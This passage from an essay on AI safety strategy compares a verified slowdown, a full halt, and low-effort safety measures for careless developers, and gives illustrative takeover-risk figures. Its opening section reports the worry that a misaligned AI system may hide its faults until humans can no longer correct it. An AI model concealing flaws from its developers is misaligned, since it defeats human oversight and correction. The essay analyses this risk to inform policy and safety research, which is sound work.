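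### Three recommendations

The AI Futures Project wants a verified slowdown, mainly because it considers a few months too short to make superintelligence safe. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that a misaligned AI system may hide its faults until people can no longer correct them, so developers can't simply test for every danger and fix what they find. He also said that they may have to stop and restart training several times on the way to superintelligence, and that safe designs may take longer to build. He doubts that even a decade would be enough for human researchers alone. But he thinks a billion honest AI researchers of human ability, thinking 100 times as fast, could plausibly solve the problem in a few years.

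The project's September summary for policymakers recommends starting with greater transparency, more AI expertise in government, chip tracking, enforcement of existing export controls, and research on verification. 80,000 Hours reports that the first verification hardware would cost less than $10 billion and that verification would add 0.1–1% to the cost of each new data centre. Both amounts are small compared with the cost of the data centres.

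A common objection to Plan A is that neither the US nor China would ever adopt it. Mowshowitz answers, "Not with that attitude". He has a point, since a scenario's weight depends partly on how many people work towards it, and a low weight doesn't show that the work is useless. But supporters of Plan S could give the same answer, so it doesn't show which plan deserves the effort.

Barnett and Scher favour a halt because they consider it the most credible way to avoid human extinction. They argue that even people who doubt that AI systems will be misaligned have reason to support building the means to stop AI development, because governments could use the same monitoring and enforcement against terrorism and other threats to national security. Much of this early work, including the monitoring and enforcement, would also help Plan A.

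The two groups differ over which failure is more likely. Kokotajlo's greatest concern about Plan A is that regulators will approve something dangerous, and he says that anyone who fears this very much should choose Plan S. The commenter who saw momentum for Plan S also argued that Plan A is far more complex and can fail in many more ways. The main reply, as before, is that a ban on all progress won't last. Suppose, for illustration, that the risk of takeover is 15% if a halt lasts until alignment is solved, and 75% if it collapses into a race. The halt is then safer than Plan A, with its risk of 28%, only if it has at least a 78% chance of lasting:

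(75 − 28) / (75 − 15) ≈ 0.78.

The commenter also objected to handing control to AI systems within little more than a decade, even if the handoff went as planned. This objection concerns Plan A's goal, so it applies whatever the estimated risk of takeover.

Shlegeris's account of ten concerned employees in a careless company supports a third kind of work, preparing for futures in which developers make little safety effort. In the illustrative estimate, Plan D contributes 18.75 of the 43.24 points of takeover risk from the named plans, or 43%, while Plan A contributes 5%. During a race, employees with few allies and little computing power would not have the time or authority to develop safety measures, so they would need ones that already work and take little labor or computing power. Researchers can start developing such measures now, without waiting for Congress or China to act.

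The benefit could still be small. If Kokotajlo is right that hurried developers have only a 10% chance of avoiding takeover, low-effort measures may fail against systems much harder to control than today's. Developers might also use safer methods as a reason to move faster, as the laboratories do in Gan's model. The case for this work is strongest for someone who shares Greenblatt's view that racing developers have about a 50% chance of avoiding takeover, and has more influence inside an AI company than over whether governments make a deal.
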